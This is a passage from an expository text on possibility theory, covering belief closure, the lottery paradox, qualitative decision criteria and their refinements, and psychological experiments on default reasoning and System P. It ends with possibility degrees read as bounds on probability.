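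His best example is scientific measurement. For any single measurement, we can be sure that it is accurate to within three standard deviations, but we can be just as sure that at least one of a great many measurements is not. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that a single measurement is off by more than this is 0.27%, and the chance that at least one of two thousand is off by more is over 99%. There is usually no particular measurement to reject, and throwing them all out would be absurd. A scientist who keeps them all has beliefs that cannot all be true, though no single belief contradicts itself.

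Kyburg also shows that much of logic survives without closure. Any consequence of a single accepted proposition is at least as probable as that proposition, so we can accept it too. If each of k premises has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probability that at least one is false is at most kε, so their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not they are independent. A conclusion from ten premises with a probability of 0.99 each therefore has a probability of at least 0.9, and it takes at least a hundred such premises to derive a contradiction. Arguments become weaker as premises are added, which Kyburg regards as an advantage. In possibilistic logic, by contrast, a conclusion from a hundred premises at the same level is as certain as a conclusion from one.

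Dubois and colleagues grant part of this. They ended their 1998 paper by saying that closure under conjunction is not always intuitively plausible for partial beliefs, and that closed belief sets may therefore not be fully suited to modelling belief. They suggested a weaker kind of closure, in which someone may hold several closed sets that contradict each other without combining them. The 2004 paper repeats the point. The theorem supports possibility theory only for someone who already wants closed beliefs. Someone who finds closure implausible can use it as an argument against possibility rankings.

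Closure and high probability protect against different errors. With the big-stepped distribution above, closure has the benefit that all the accepted beliefs follow from s₁, so they are true together with a probability of 0.6. But there is also a 40% chance that s₁ is false, which is a lot for something the reasoner treats as a premise. Under Kyburg's rule, each belief may have a probability of 0.99 while the whole set is certain to contain an error. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* reports that the computer scientist David Poole analysed how various systems of default reasoning respond to the lottery paradox and found that every one has to give up something desirable, such as closure under conjunction. One solution he considered is to treat some combinations of default rules as inconsistent, and possibility theory does this for the lottery. If the rules are that each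 ticket generally loses, and one ticket must win, every state is an exception to some rule, so no ranking satisfies them all.

### Adding up small chances without losing negligibility

Possibility rankings, unlike probabilities, are not additive. Two propositions can therefore rank equally because of a part they share, even if their other parts rank differently, as with "office or library" and "office or home". Additivity and negligibility conflict as soon as there are ties, as the argument about s₁, s₂ and s₃ showed. *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations* (Dubois and Fargier 2012, first published in 2004) describes ways to keep part of both properties.

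*Discrimax likelihood* compares two propositions by removing the states they share and comparing the possibility degrees of what remains. "Office or library" now ranks above "office or home", because the library ranks above home. The accepted beliefs do not change, since A and "not A" have no states in common. But ties are no longer transitive. In the fair lottery, "ticket 1 or 2 wins" ties with "ticket 3 wins", and "ticket 3 wins" ties with "ticket 1 wins". Yet "ticket 1 or 2 wins" ranks above "ticket 1 wins", because removing the shared state leaves ticket 2 in the first proposition and no states in the second.

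Ties become transitive under a wider definition of big-stepped probability, which allows several states to be equally probable as long as each is more probable than all the strictly less probable states together. The distribution 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 is an example. The order of the states is still enough to compare any two propositions. One compares how many states each has at the highest level of probability, then at the next level if they tie, and so on. But the accepted beliefs are no longer closed under conjunction. Someone with this distribution accepts "not s₁" and "not s₂", each with probability 0.6, but not their conjunction, which has probability 0.2. The paradox also returns for the fair lottery, which satisfies the wider definition because all its states are equally probable.

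*Lexicographic probabilities* separate the two kinds of comparison. They sort the states into blocks, with ordinary probabilities inside each block, and every state in a block is more probable than all the lower blocks together. Lehmann's *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014), first published in 1996, reaches a similar structure by changing the axioms that the statistician L. J. Savage used to derive probabilities from preferences. In Lehmann's version, one event can be negligible compared with another, so considering it alongside the other never changes which of two actions a person prefers.

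Blocks suit the lottery well if the draw is less likely to be cancelled than any given ticket is to win. The 1,000 possible winners go in the top block and "the draw is cancelled" goes in the block below. The reasoner gives each ticket the same small chance of winning and accepts only what holds for every outcome in the top block. They therefore accept that the draw will take place, but never that a particular ticket will lose. With a thousand tickets, the chance of cancellation must be below one in a thousand, and with a million tickets below one in a million, which few lotteries could guarantee.

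## Choosing between actions when uncertainty is only ranked

Someone who accepts that a colleague is in her office could simply act as if it were true and walk over. This takes no account of what happens if the belief is false. The usual way to take every state into account is to maximise expected utility. An *act* assigns a consequence to each state, and *utility* measures how good a consequence is. If p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what act f leads to in that state, then

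expected utility of f = the sum over all states s of p(s) × u(f(s)).

On an ordinal scale, neither the products nor the sum mean anything. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, show what goes wrong if one calculates anyway. Two states are equally plausible, and there are four consequences, from x₁ (the best) to x₄ (the worst). Act f leads to x₁ in one state and x₄ in the other, while act g leads to x₂ and x₃. If we know only the order of the consequences, any numbers in that order will do as utilities:

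| Utilities of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The choice between f and g depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

### A pessimistic criterion and an optimistic one

In 1995, Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, replaced the sum and the products with operations that use only order. Suppose that utilities are levels on the same scale as possibility degrees, with 1 for an ideal consequence and 0 for the worst. Then

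pessimistic value of f = the minimum over states s of max(1 − π(s), u(f(s))).

The value is low only if some state is both plausible and bad. A fully possible state contributes its utility, because 1 − π(s) is then 0. A barely possible state contributes a high level whatever its utility, so it can't lower the minimum much. Under total ignorance every state is fully possible, and the criterion becomes the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of judging an act by its worst possible consequence.

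The optimistic counterpart is

optimistic value of f = the maximum over states s of min(π(s), u(f(s))),

which is high as soon as some plausible state has a good consequence.

Suppose someone needs the colleague's signature today. The library is shut and she is not travelling, so she is either in her office (possibility 1) or at home (0.4). Act A is to take the document to her office, which is ideal if she is there and fails completely if she is not. Act B is to email it, which gets an electronic signature a little later, wherever she is.

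| | Utility if in office | Utility if at home | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: walk over | 1 | 0 | min(1, 0.6) = 0.6 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| B: email | 0.8 | 0.8 | min(0.8, 0.8) = 0.8 | max(0.8, 0.4) = 0.8 |

A pessimist sends the email and an optimist walks over.

The pessimistic value of walking over, 0.6, is also the certainty that the colleague is in her office. If an act can only succeed completely or fail completely, its pessimistic value is the certainty of success and its optimistic value is the possibility of success. For other acts, the pessimistic value is the highest λ such that the person is certain, at least to degree λ, that the result will have a utility of at least λ. The optimistic value is defined the same way, with possibility in place of certainty.

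Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, first published in 1998, point out that such a value is a median, whereas expected utility is an average. The pessimistic value of an act with two possible results is the middle one of three levels: the utility of the better result, the utility of the worse result, and the certainty of getting the better one. Their example is a lottery whose organisers replace the prize, a trip to the seaside, with a less attractive trip to the mountains. Let the seaside have utility 1, the mountains 0.8 and winning nothing 0. If a ticket holder's certainty of winning is 0.6, the ticket is worth 0.6 before and after the change. If it is 0.9, the ticket's value falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the same as a guaranteed trip to the mountains. Someone who maximises expected utility would always value the ticket less after the change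 and would always prefer the guaranteed trip to the new ticket.

A person who can only rank what is plausible has no numbers to average, and this is a better reason to give up averaging than the fact that a decision is made only once. Dubois and colleagues comment that averaging treats a decision as if the person faced it repeatedly, and they intend their criteria for decisions made once. But Savage derived expected utility from conditions on a person's preferences that do not mention repetition, so averaging can apply to a single decision too.

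### One scale for plausibility and preference

The pessimist's choice depends on comparing 0.8, the utility of an electronic signature, with 0.6, the certainty that the colleague is in her office. If the electronic signature had utility 0.5, it would still rank between the ideal result and failure. But the pessimistic value of emailing would drop to 0.5, and the pessimist would walk over. A ranking of places and a separate ranking of results therefore do not settle the choice. Fargier and Perny give an example with a similar reversal, and conclude that these criteria, like expected utility, use information that the two rankings do not contain.

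The assumption that plausibility and preference share one scale is called *commensurability*. One can obtain the missing comparisons by asking the person to choose between a sure result and a gamble, such as a guaranteed electronic signature and an ink signature that depends on the colleague being in. Dubois and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and note that classical utility theory makes it too.

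Savage's approach shows what the assumption amounts to. Dubois and colleagues follow it for finitely many states and consequences, deriving possibility degrees and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, including imaginary ones. Each level on their scale is a class of acts that the person finds equally good. Bets on events and guaranteed consequences are both acts, so they end up on the same scale. For the pessimistic criterion, the person's preferences must satisfy five conditions:

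1. The person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
2. Not all consequences are equally good.
3. Getting a better guaranteed result in some of the states, with everything else unchanged, never makes an act worse.
4. If f is better than g and better than getting y for certain, then f is still better than g after every result of g below y has been raised to y.
5. If g and h are both better than f, then so is the act that gives, in each state, the worse of the results of g and h.

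Every ranking of acts that satisfies these conditions is the ranking by pessimistic value for some possibility distribution and some utility function. For the optimistic criterion, the last two conditions are replaced by their duals. If g and a guaranteed y are both better than f, then g remains better than f when every result of g above y is lowered to y. And if f is better than both g and h, then f is also better than the act that gives the better of g's and h's results in each state.

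Condition 5 makes the uncertainty possibilistic. For bets that pay 1 or 0, it leads to the rule that a conjunction is as certain as its less certain part. But it is easy to find reasonable people who violate it. With the fair die from the discussion of accepted beliefs, someone may well prefer betting on "at most 4" to betting on a coin toss, and likewise for "at least 3". The condition then requires them to prefer betting on "3 or 4" to betting on the coin toss, even though "3 or 4" has a probability of only 1/3.

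Limiting a prize can also reverse an expected-utility preference. Dubois and colleagues compare an act that pays 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise, averaging 930.14, with one that pays 3 with probability 0.93 and 100 otherwise, averaging 9.79. By expected utility, the first act and a guaranteed 10 are both better than the second act. But if the first act's large prize is cut to 10, its average falls to 9.44, below the second act's. The optimistic criterion's conditions forbid this reversal.

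The conditions describe the choices of someone whose judgements of uncertainty are possibilistic, rather than rational choice in general. We can test whether a person's judgements are possibilistic by looking at their choices. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* presents this as the purpose of the axioms.

### A better act that only ties

Another act, C, sends the document through an app that works like email if the colleague is in her office but gives the ideal result if she is at home, so its utilities are 0.8 and 1. C is never worse than email and is better if she is at home. Its pessimistic value is min(0.8, 1) = 0.8 and its optimistic value is max(0.8, 0.4) = 0.8, so C ties with B under both criteria.

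The principle of *strict Pareto dominance* is to prefer an act that is never worse than another and sometimes better. *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fargier and Sabbadin, 2003) points out that qualitative decision models generally violate this principle, whereas expected utility satisfies it if every state has a positive probability. The possibilistic criteria violate it because a minimum or maximum depends on a single state, just as one contradiction can drown unrelated beliefs in possibilistic logic.

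The same example violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires that if two acts have the same result in some states, changing that shared result does not change the preference between them. B and C have the same result in the office, and C is better at home. If the office result were 1 instead of 0.8, the pessimistic value of C would be 1 and that of B would still be 0.8, so the pessimist would prefer C instead of being indifferent.

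The problem gets worse when decisions follow one another, because a single value then has to summarize a whole plan. *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a startup owner who twice chooses between saving and advertising. One plan guarantees a utility of at least 0.5. Another is the same except that, in one situation, the owner saves instead of advertising and may end up with 0.3. Both plans have the value 0.5 under both criteria.

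To find out how often a basic criterion ties a plan with a better one, Ben Amor and colleagues generated random problems with two to seven successive decisions and ten levels of utility and possibility. They computed the best plans under each basic criterion and under a refined version that breaks ties. At most 82% of the plans that were optimal under a basic criterion were also optimal under its refinement, and the share fell as the number of decisions grew. In a second set of problems, where different courses of events can lead to the same situation, the share for the optimistic criterion never exceeded 60%. Because the problems are artificial, the percentages are a poor guide to real decisions, but they show that such ties are common.

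### Comparing the remaining states

Fargier and Sabbadin's refinement keeps all the states in the comparison instead of only the decisive one. For the pessimistic criterion, it works as follows:

1. For each state, write down the pair of levels 1 − π(s) and u(f(s)), with the higher one first.
2. Compare two pairs by their higher levels and, if these tie, by their lower levels.
3. List each act's pairs from worst to best.
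4. Compare the worst pairs of the two acts. If they tie, compare the next worst, and so on. The act with the better pair at the first difference is preferable.

For B the list is (0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6), and for C it is (0.8, 0), (1, 0.6). The worst pairs tie, but C has the better next pair, so C is preferable. The optimistic refinement uses π(s) instead of 1 − π(s), puts the lower level of each pair first, and starts from the best pair. It also ranks C above B. Neither refinement reverses a strict preference of the original criterion.

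Fargier and Sabbadin proved that the refined criteria are special kinds of expected utility, with big-stepped probabilities and utilities spaced in a similar way. These numbers, for example, reproduce the refined rankings of the three acts:

| Refined criterion | Probability that she is at home | Numbers for utility levels 0, 0.8, 1 | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 1/11 | 0, 0.999, 1 | 0.909 | 0.99900 | 0.99909 |
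| Optimistic | 1/1001 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1009 |

Under this translation, the pessimist considers an electronic signature almost as good as an ideal result, and the optimist considers it not much better than failure. Many other numbers give the same rankings, and one can make the comparison without choosing any numbers.

Because the refined criteria are expected utilities, they add up states, so their ranking of acts can depend on how the states are described. Suppose the colleague is most likely in her office, and the library and her home both have possibility 0.4. An act that succeeds only if she is in the library ties with one that succeeds only if she is at home. If we then describe the library as two floors, each with possibility 0.4, the refined optimistic criterion prefers the library act because it succeeds in two states instead of one. Dividing a state this way changes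 nothing under the original criteria, and that independence from how states are described was one of the main arguments for using possibility degrees instead of a single probability distribution.

For sequences of decisions, Ben Amor and colleagues extend the refinement by comparing every possible course of events in full. They prove that the extended criteria satisfy strict Pareto dominance and again amount to expected utility with big steps. However, the calculation can involve extremely small numbers. With only two decisions in a row, the level 0.1 turns into 10⁻⁹¹, and for longer problems ordinary computer arithmetic produces rounding errors. In their tests, fewer than 80% of the plans found this way were optimal under the refined criterion. Comparing the lists directly avoids these errors and takes 1.5 to 2 times as long. But if different courses of events can lead to the same situation,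 the lists can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Keeping only the 100 most important entries for each situation keeps the computation manageable, and the method then found an optimal plan in 70% to 80% of cases.

### Preferring the act that does better in the more likely states

Another option does without a common scale for results and likelihoods. Dubois, Fargier and Prade proposed in 1997 that action f is preferable to action g if the set of states in which f has the better result is more likely than the set in which g does. Fargier and Perny call this the *lifting rule*, and Bouyssou and Pirlot call it *likely dominance* in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty* (2008). The rule requires only a ranking of the results and a ranking of events by likelihood.

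Walking over has the better result if the colleague is in her office, and emailing does if she is at home. The office is more plausible, so A is preferable to both B and C. C is preferable to B because B never has a better result than C. The rule thus satisfies strict Pareto dominance. It also satisfies the sure-thing principle, because states in which two acts have equally good results don't affect the comparison. Changing the utility labels without changing their order cannot reverse a choice.

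Fargier and Perny proved that a person's preferences must follow the lifting rule, for some likelihood relation, if they meet three conditions. First, the preference between two acts depends only on which act has the better result in each state, not on the results themselves or on any other acts. Second, the person can compare all guaranteed results. Third, the order of those results is the same in every set of states that matters to the person.

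The comparison resembles a vote in which each state supports the act with the better result, and it runs into the same paradox as majority voting. In the following table, each column is an event, and the three events exclude each other:

| | E | F | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| act f | best | worst | middle |
| act g | middle | best | worst |
| act h | worst | middle | best |

If each event has probability 1/3, then f beats g, g beats h, and h beats f, each with probability 2/3. The preferences form a cycle, so the rule does not identify a best act.

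Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade asked in *Qualitative decision theory* (2002) which kinds of uncertainty avoid such circles. The table also contains the main step of the answer:

1. Suppose "E or G" is more likely than F, and "E or F" is more likely than G.
2. f is better than g in E and G and worse in F, so f is preferable to g.
3. g is better than h in E and F and worse in G, so g is preferable to h.
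4. If strict preference is transitive, f is preferable to h.
5. f is better than h only in E, so E must be more likely than "F or G".

This is the negligibility condition from the theorem about accepted beliefs. Together with some weak conditions on likelihood, it again leads to families of possibility rankings, and so excludes all probability distributions except big-stepped ones. The argument needs three outcomes of different value. With only success and failure, the preferences are transitive for any probability distribution, since acts are then ranked by their chance of success.

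A person who wants to choose using only rankings, without cyclic preferences, therefore has to use possibility rankings. This is a stronger argument for them than the one from accepted beliefs, because it doesn't assume that anyone wants closure under conjunction. But the person has to ignore everything except which result is better, and the resulting decisions are often poor.

Dubois and Fargier, in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, describe such rules as either indecisive or too adventurous. Under total ignorance, two acts tie whenever each is better in some state, so walking over ties with emailing, although a pessimist would email. Ties are also not transitive. If the office and home are equally possible, and acts A, B and C have utilities (0, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) in those two states, then A ties with both B and C, but B and C do not tie with each other. If the person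 has several rankings, one act is preferable to another only if it is preferable under all of them, so many pairs of acts remain unranked.

If the states do differ in plausibility, the choice between two acts depends only on the most plausible states in which they differ. Suppose someone is deciding whether to insure a house. A fire is less plausible than no fire, and without a fire the owner is better off not having paid the premium. So the rule recommends against insurance, even if the premium is tiny and a fire would be ruinous. The pessimistic criterion can recommend insurance, because it can compare the loss of the premium with the possibility of a fire. If fire has possibility 0.3, going uninsured has a pessimistic value of at most 0.7, while being insured has the value 0.9 if that is the utility of owning the house minus the premium.

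Bouyssou and Pirlot trace this behaviour to how the rule treats differences between results. Their general model of choice includes both expected utility and likely dominance. In this model, a person assesses how much better one result is than the other in each state, then combines these assessments. Expected utility can distinguish any number of levels of difference, while likely dominance distinguishes only better, equal and worse, so saving the premium counts as much as saving the house.

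## Experiments on whether people reason this way

The theorems about accepted beliefs and about choice describe a reasoner whose confidence takes the form of possibility rankings, but they do not show that people reason this way. Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments of possibility and certainty follow the max and min rules, and whether the conclusions people draw from default rules obey System P. Someone's conclusions could obey System P even if their judgments did not follow the max and min rules, since near-certain probabilities lead to the same conclusions as possibility rankings.

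### How people judge "and" and "or"

Raufaste and Da Silva Neves (1998), in *Empirical Evaluation of Possibility Theory in Human Radiological Diagnosis*, showed 24 films to four experienced radiologists and recorded their diagnoses and how confident they were in them. The radiologists' confidence in a conjunction fitted the min rule, under which a conjunction is as certain as its least certain part, and differed significantly from the product of their confidences in the two parts. Their answers about disjunctions fitted possibility theory and probability theory equally well.

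This comparison is unfair to probability theory, which requires multiplication only when two propositions are independent. If one finding has probability 0.8 and another 0.6, their conjunction can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The product is 0.48, and the minimum, 0.6, is correct if the less probable finding never occurs without the other. Findings on the same film often occur together, so the result is evidence only against treating them as independent. The radiologists also gave the same levels whether the experimenters asked for subjective probabilities or for degrees of possibility. They may have had a single sense of confidence and reported it on whichever scale they were given.

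Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that about 80% of people rank "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller" (cited in Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2007, *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*). This is a problem for both probability theory and possibility theory as accounts of how people reason, because a conjunction can't be more probable, more possible or more certain than one of its parts.

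The psychologist John Fisk has nonetheless used Shackle's theory of potential surprise to explain this error. Related experiments found that people make it more often when one part of the conjunction makes the other more likely, but that the strength of the link has no direct effect. *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) also covers disjunctions. People who notice only that one thing favours another, and not by how much, seem to be reasoning ordinally. But in Shackle's theory a conjunction is at least as surprising as each of its parts, so the explanation needs a further assumption about how people turn surprise into an estimate.

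### Default rules that nobody presented as rules

In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste tested System P without showing participants any arguments. They gave 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse, none trained in logic, 46 questions about strangers supposedly picked from a phone book. One question was how possible it is that Simon A. is a vegetarian and enjoys bullfights, and another was how possible it is that he is a vegetarian and does not. The students marked a point on a line from "not possible at all" to "entirely possible", or circled a stretch of the line if they were unsure. Following the possibilistic definition of a default rule, a student counted as accepting "vegetarians generally don't enjoy bullfights" if they rated the second combination as more possible than the first.

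The questions came in mixed order, so the students had no reason to notice that some rules were premises for others. The researchers then checked whether students who accepted the premises of a postulate also tended to accept its conclusion. They tested the postulates already introduced and *Cut*, which follows from them. Under *Cut*, if p generally brings q, and "p and q" generally brings r, then p generally brings r.

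In the table, "same verdict" is the share of students who either accepted all the premises and the conclusion, or rejected the conclusion and at least one premise. The next column gives the share expected if students' judgments of the premises and the conclusion were unrelated. The association ranges from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

| Postulate | Conclusion tested | Same verdict | Expected if unrelated | Association |
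| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| And | lawyers don't dye their hair red and have a large income | 83% | 65% | 0.55 |
| Or | people who eat a lot of sweets or rarely brush their teeth have cavities | 75% | 55% | 0.49 |
| Rational monotony | lawyers who speak Italian have a large income | 72% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Cut | smokers rarely ask for a light | 63% | 47% | 0.32 |
| Cautious monotony | lawyers with a large income don't dye their hair red | 75% | 66% | 0.29 |
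| Right weakening | people entering high school don't have the right to vote | 63% | 52% | 0.22 |

All six associations are statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that human inference is rational by the standard of System P, subject to further tests. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because a postulate requires everyone who accepts the premises to accept the conclusion, whereas the test measures only whether the two tend to go together. For cautious monotony, students gave the same verdict on both only nine percentage points more often than they would have if the judgments were unrelated. But not all the remaining students violated the postulate, since someone can reject a premise and still accept the conclusion for another reason. The researchers deliberately counted such cases against their hypothesis to make the test stricter.

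The test failed completely for left logical equivalence, the rule that equivalent conditions have the same conclusions. The students were supposed to treat "is a vegetarian" and "does not eat meat" as equivalent and to draw the same conclusion about bullfights from both, but none accepted both the premises and the conclusion. Accepting the equivalence required giving possibility zero to a vegetarian who eats meat and to a non-vegetarian who does not. Most people can imagine one or the other, so the result probably reflects the students' ideas about vegetarians more than their logic.

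The final version of the study, from 2002, also tested *monotony*, the classical principle that adding a condition never cancels a conclusion. Pfeifer and Kleiter report that monotony held for one of three contents and failed for the other two. The cases where it failed are the most informative, because where monotony holds, classical logic predicts the same answers as the postulates. Bonnefon reports in *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* that cut, cautious monotony and "and" still held in those cases, while the support for rational monotony was weaker. Cut also failed for one of the two contents tested. It is awkward for a postulate to hold for rules about smokers and fail for rules about another group, since a postulate is supposed to hold whatever the rules are about.

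### Penguins' legs and Nixon's pacifism

In 2005 Benferhat, Bonnefon and Da Silva Neves presented the rules openly as arguments, using thirteen patterns of inference. According to Pfeifer and Kleiter, the answers agreed with left logical equivalence, right weakening, "or", "and" and cut, but were inconclusive about cautious monotony and rational monotony. Left logical equivalence did well this time, which supports the suspicion that the example about vegetarians caused its earlier poor result.

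The experiment also tested *property inheritance* (concluding that penguins have legs, as other birds do) and *ambiguity preservation* (leaving open whether Nixon is a pacifist). The results supported both as features of human reasoning.

The same researchers also compared people's conclusions with three bolder methods: minimum specificity, lexicographic closure and a method derived from belief functions. People's reasoning resembled lexicographic closure but not the other two. Minimum specificity is possibility theory's standard way of going beyond System P, and ordinary people, like logicians, appear to see its drowning effect as a fault. But the resemblance to lexicographic closure does not fit perfectly with the finding that people preserve ambiguity, because lexicographic closure does not always do so. It yields the conclusion that Republican Quakers are pacifists once the irrelevant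 rules about baseball are added.

### Coherent conditional probability

Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter, psychologists in Salzburg, think that people use probabilities when they reason with defaults. They take "if A, normally B" to mean that the probability of B given A is high, for instance above 1/2. A person's probabilities are *coherent* if no set of bets based on them guarantees a loss. Given the probabilities of the premises, coherence sets a lowest and a highest probability for the conclusion. These limits are informative for the rules of System P, but for monotony and contraposition they are 0 and 1.

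They ran four experiments with 154 students. A typical task said that 89% of the guests at a prom wear glasses and 91% wear a black suit, and asked what percentage of those with glasses wear a suit. At least 80% of the guests must have both, and 80 out of 89 is about 90%, so the answer lies between about 90% and 100%. This inference is a numerical version of cautious monotony. Another group received the same task without the percentage who wear glasses. Any answer from 0% to 100% is then possible, because the guests with glasses could all be among those without suits. The students could answer with a single percentage or a range.

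| Argument | In System P? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious monotony | yes | 52% of answers coherent |
| Cut | yes | 55% coherent, and 66% with a clearer story |
| Right weakening | yes | 87% coherent, and 33 of 35 students with a clearer story |
| Monotony | no | 27% of answers ranged from about 0 to at least 91% |
| Contraposition | no | 35% to 60% of students gave a range from at most 7% to at least 93% |
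| Transitivity | no | most students did not see that nothing follows |

Pfeifer and Kleiter consider it a good result that about half the answers were coherent, because an answer can relate to the correct range in six ways and only one of them is coherent. But the six are not equally likely. In the tasks on cautious monotony and cut, a student who copies the second percentage always gives a coherent answer. In the prom task, that answer is 91%. In the cut task, if 89% of the cars in a parking lot are blue and 91% of those have grey tyre caps, the share with grey caps is between 81% and 92%, so 91% is again coherent. Some students did copy, since in the task without glasses more than half took their upper limit straight from the premise.

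Transitivity is the clearest failure. If 89% of the cars in the lot are blue, and 91% of blue cars *in general* have grey caps, the blue cars in this lot could all be exceptions. The students answered as if the second figure were about the cars in the lot, which turns the argument into cut. Pfeifer and Kleiter explain this by the conventions of conversation, since a speaker who has been talking about one parking lot is presumably still talking about it. In the last experiment they made the difference explicit, distinguishing skiers in one cable car from skiers in the whole resort, but the answers hardly changed. They suggest that the conversational habit may be too strong, or that people simplify because three properties are too many to handle at once. Both are plausible, but the experiment was designed to confirm the conversational explanation and did not do so.

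### Results that would separate the two accounts

Most of these findings are evidence against classical logic but do not favour either of its rivals. Possibility theory also rejects monotony, contraposition and transitivity for default rules, and accepts all of System P.

The results from the students in Toulouse don't settle the matter either. A student who read "how possible" as "how probable" would rate "p and q" above "p and not q" whenever they gave q a probability above 1/2 given p. This reading predicts much the same answers. Suppose that 95% of lawyers don't dye their hair red and 80% have a large income. Then at least 75% fit both descriptions, so a probabilist will also accept the conjunction. The two theories predict different answers only when the premises are moderately probable, as in the earlier example of the fair die. An experiment that joined many such premises would test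 "and" much better than one about lawyers.

The format of the Salzburg experiments favours probability. Percentages of guests and cars add up, and ordinal possibility theory was never meant to replace counting. It does not predict that the answer about suits should lie between 90% and 100%. In earlier experiments on "and", which also used percentages, Pfeifer and Kleiter found more answers below the coherent range than above it. The min rule gives exactly the upper limit of that range, so some of the coherent answers may come from people who follow it, while answers below the range fit neither probability nor the min rule. Since the tasks did not use the word "if", they show more about how people handle proportions than about what people mean by a conditional.

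Raufaste, Da Silva Neves and Mariné argued in 2003 that people's uncertainty about an event may be poorly correlated with their uncertainty about its opposite, a pattern that possibility degrees can express and a single probability cannot. Pfeifer and Kleiter reply that an interval of probabilities can express it too. Their reply answers the objection to probability in general, but not the objection to using a single probability for each event.

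Among the patterns already tested, rational monotony is the best candidate for distinguishing reasoning by possibility rankings from reasoning by high probabilities. Any single possibility ranking obeys it, but it is not part of System P and does not follow from high probabilities. Da Silva Neves and colleagues thought their early result suggested that Adams's logic of near-certain probabilities might not describe people well. The later evidence is weaker. Bonnefon calls rational monotony only plausibly supported where monotony fails, Pfeifer and Kleiter read the same study as not corroborating it, and the 2005 experiment was inconclusive.

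### What people's answers can show about a norm

Whether an answer is a mistake depends on the norm used to judge it. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a secret rule and propose other triples to discover it. Most guess something like "increasing even numbers" and propose triples that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12. The rule is "increasing numbers", so they are always told that these triples fit. Wason, following Karl Popper, thought it irrational not to try to refute one's guess.

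Da Silva Neves and Raufaste (2005), in *A psychological study of bipolarity in the possibilistic framework*, defend the participants without new data. They distinguish three results of a test, from most to least certain: it shows that a hypothesis is impossible, it produces an example that supports the hypothesis, or it merely fails to rule the hypothesis out. Proposing a triple that fits one's guess always leads to one of the first two results, while proposing one that does not fit can lead to the third. This argument assumes that all the outcomes are equally likely and that people rank the three results in that order, which the researchers leave to later experiments. It also does little to defend participants in Wason's own version, where the guess is narrower than the rule, so a triple that fits the guess can never refute it.

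L. J. Cohen went further in 1981 and argued that no experiment can show people to be irrational. He compared reasoning with grammar. In both, he held, people have internal rules that make up their competence, but their performance falls short when attention or memory fails. Pfeifer and Kleiter offer System P as such a theory of competence. This makes the theory hard to test, because if half the answers are coherent, those can be taken as evidence of competence and the rest blamed on lapses in performance.

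Bonnefon argues that the postulates are worth testing against people because human inference copes with exceptions, adapts and generally works. If so, the fact that nearly everyone follows a pattern, such as right weakening, is some evidence for it. But agreement is not decisive, since 80% of people wrongly judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts in the Linda problem. Da Silva Neves and colleagues use System P to judge whether students are rational, and also hope that the students' answers will support or undermine the postulates proposed in artificial intelligence. This risks circularity, because the same answers cannot both be judged by the postulates and test them. The wider dispute over norms is unsettled. *From Is to Ought* (Elqayam and Over, 2016) collects defences of norms in a softened form alongside proposals to study thought without them.

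Experiments bear more directly on how to build a system that uses an expert's rules. The system takes a rule to mean that its examples are more plausible than its exceptions, and draws conclusions from that. If experts mean something else, the conclusions are not theirs, even if the logic is sound. A programmer would probably have entered "vegetarian" and "does not eat meat" as equivalent and carried every conclusion about one over to the other. None of the 88 students in Toulouse carried over every conclusion.

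## Numerical possibility degrees as bounds on probability

In numerical possibility theory, N(A) is the lowest probability A can have, given what someone knows, and Π(A) is the highest. Together they form an interval of probabilities, much like the intervals that Pfeifer and Kleiter preferred to possibility degrees. The max and min rules stay the same, but the levels are now real numbers with meaningful differences and ratios, so changing the numbers changes what they mean even if their order stays the same.

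### The set of probabilities behind a distribution

On this reading, a possibility distribution π stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely every P such that

P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every proposition A.

Since N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), every such P also satisfies N(A) ≤ P(A). Dubois and Prade note that if π is normalised, the set of such P is never empty, and Π(A) is the highest probability that any member of the set gives A.

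P belongs to the set if, for each α, the states above level α have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so there is no need to check every proposition. The colleague's levels are 1 for the office, 0.7 for the library, 0.4 for home and 0.1 for abroad. The office must therefore have a probability of at least 0.3, the office and library together at least 0.6, and everywhere but abroad at least 0.9. These are the same three statements that made up her ranking before, with their certainty levels now used as lower bounds on probability.

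All of these distributions meet the conditions:

| Office | Library | Home | Abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

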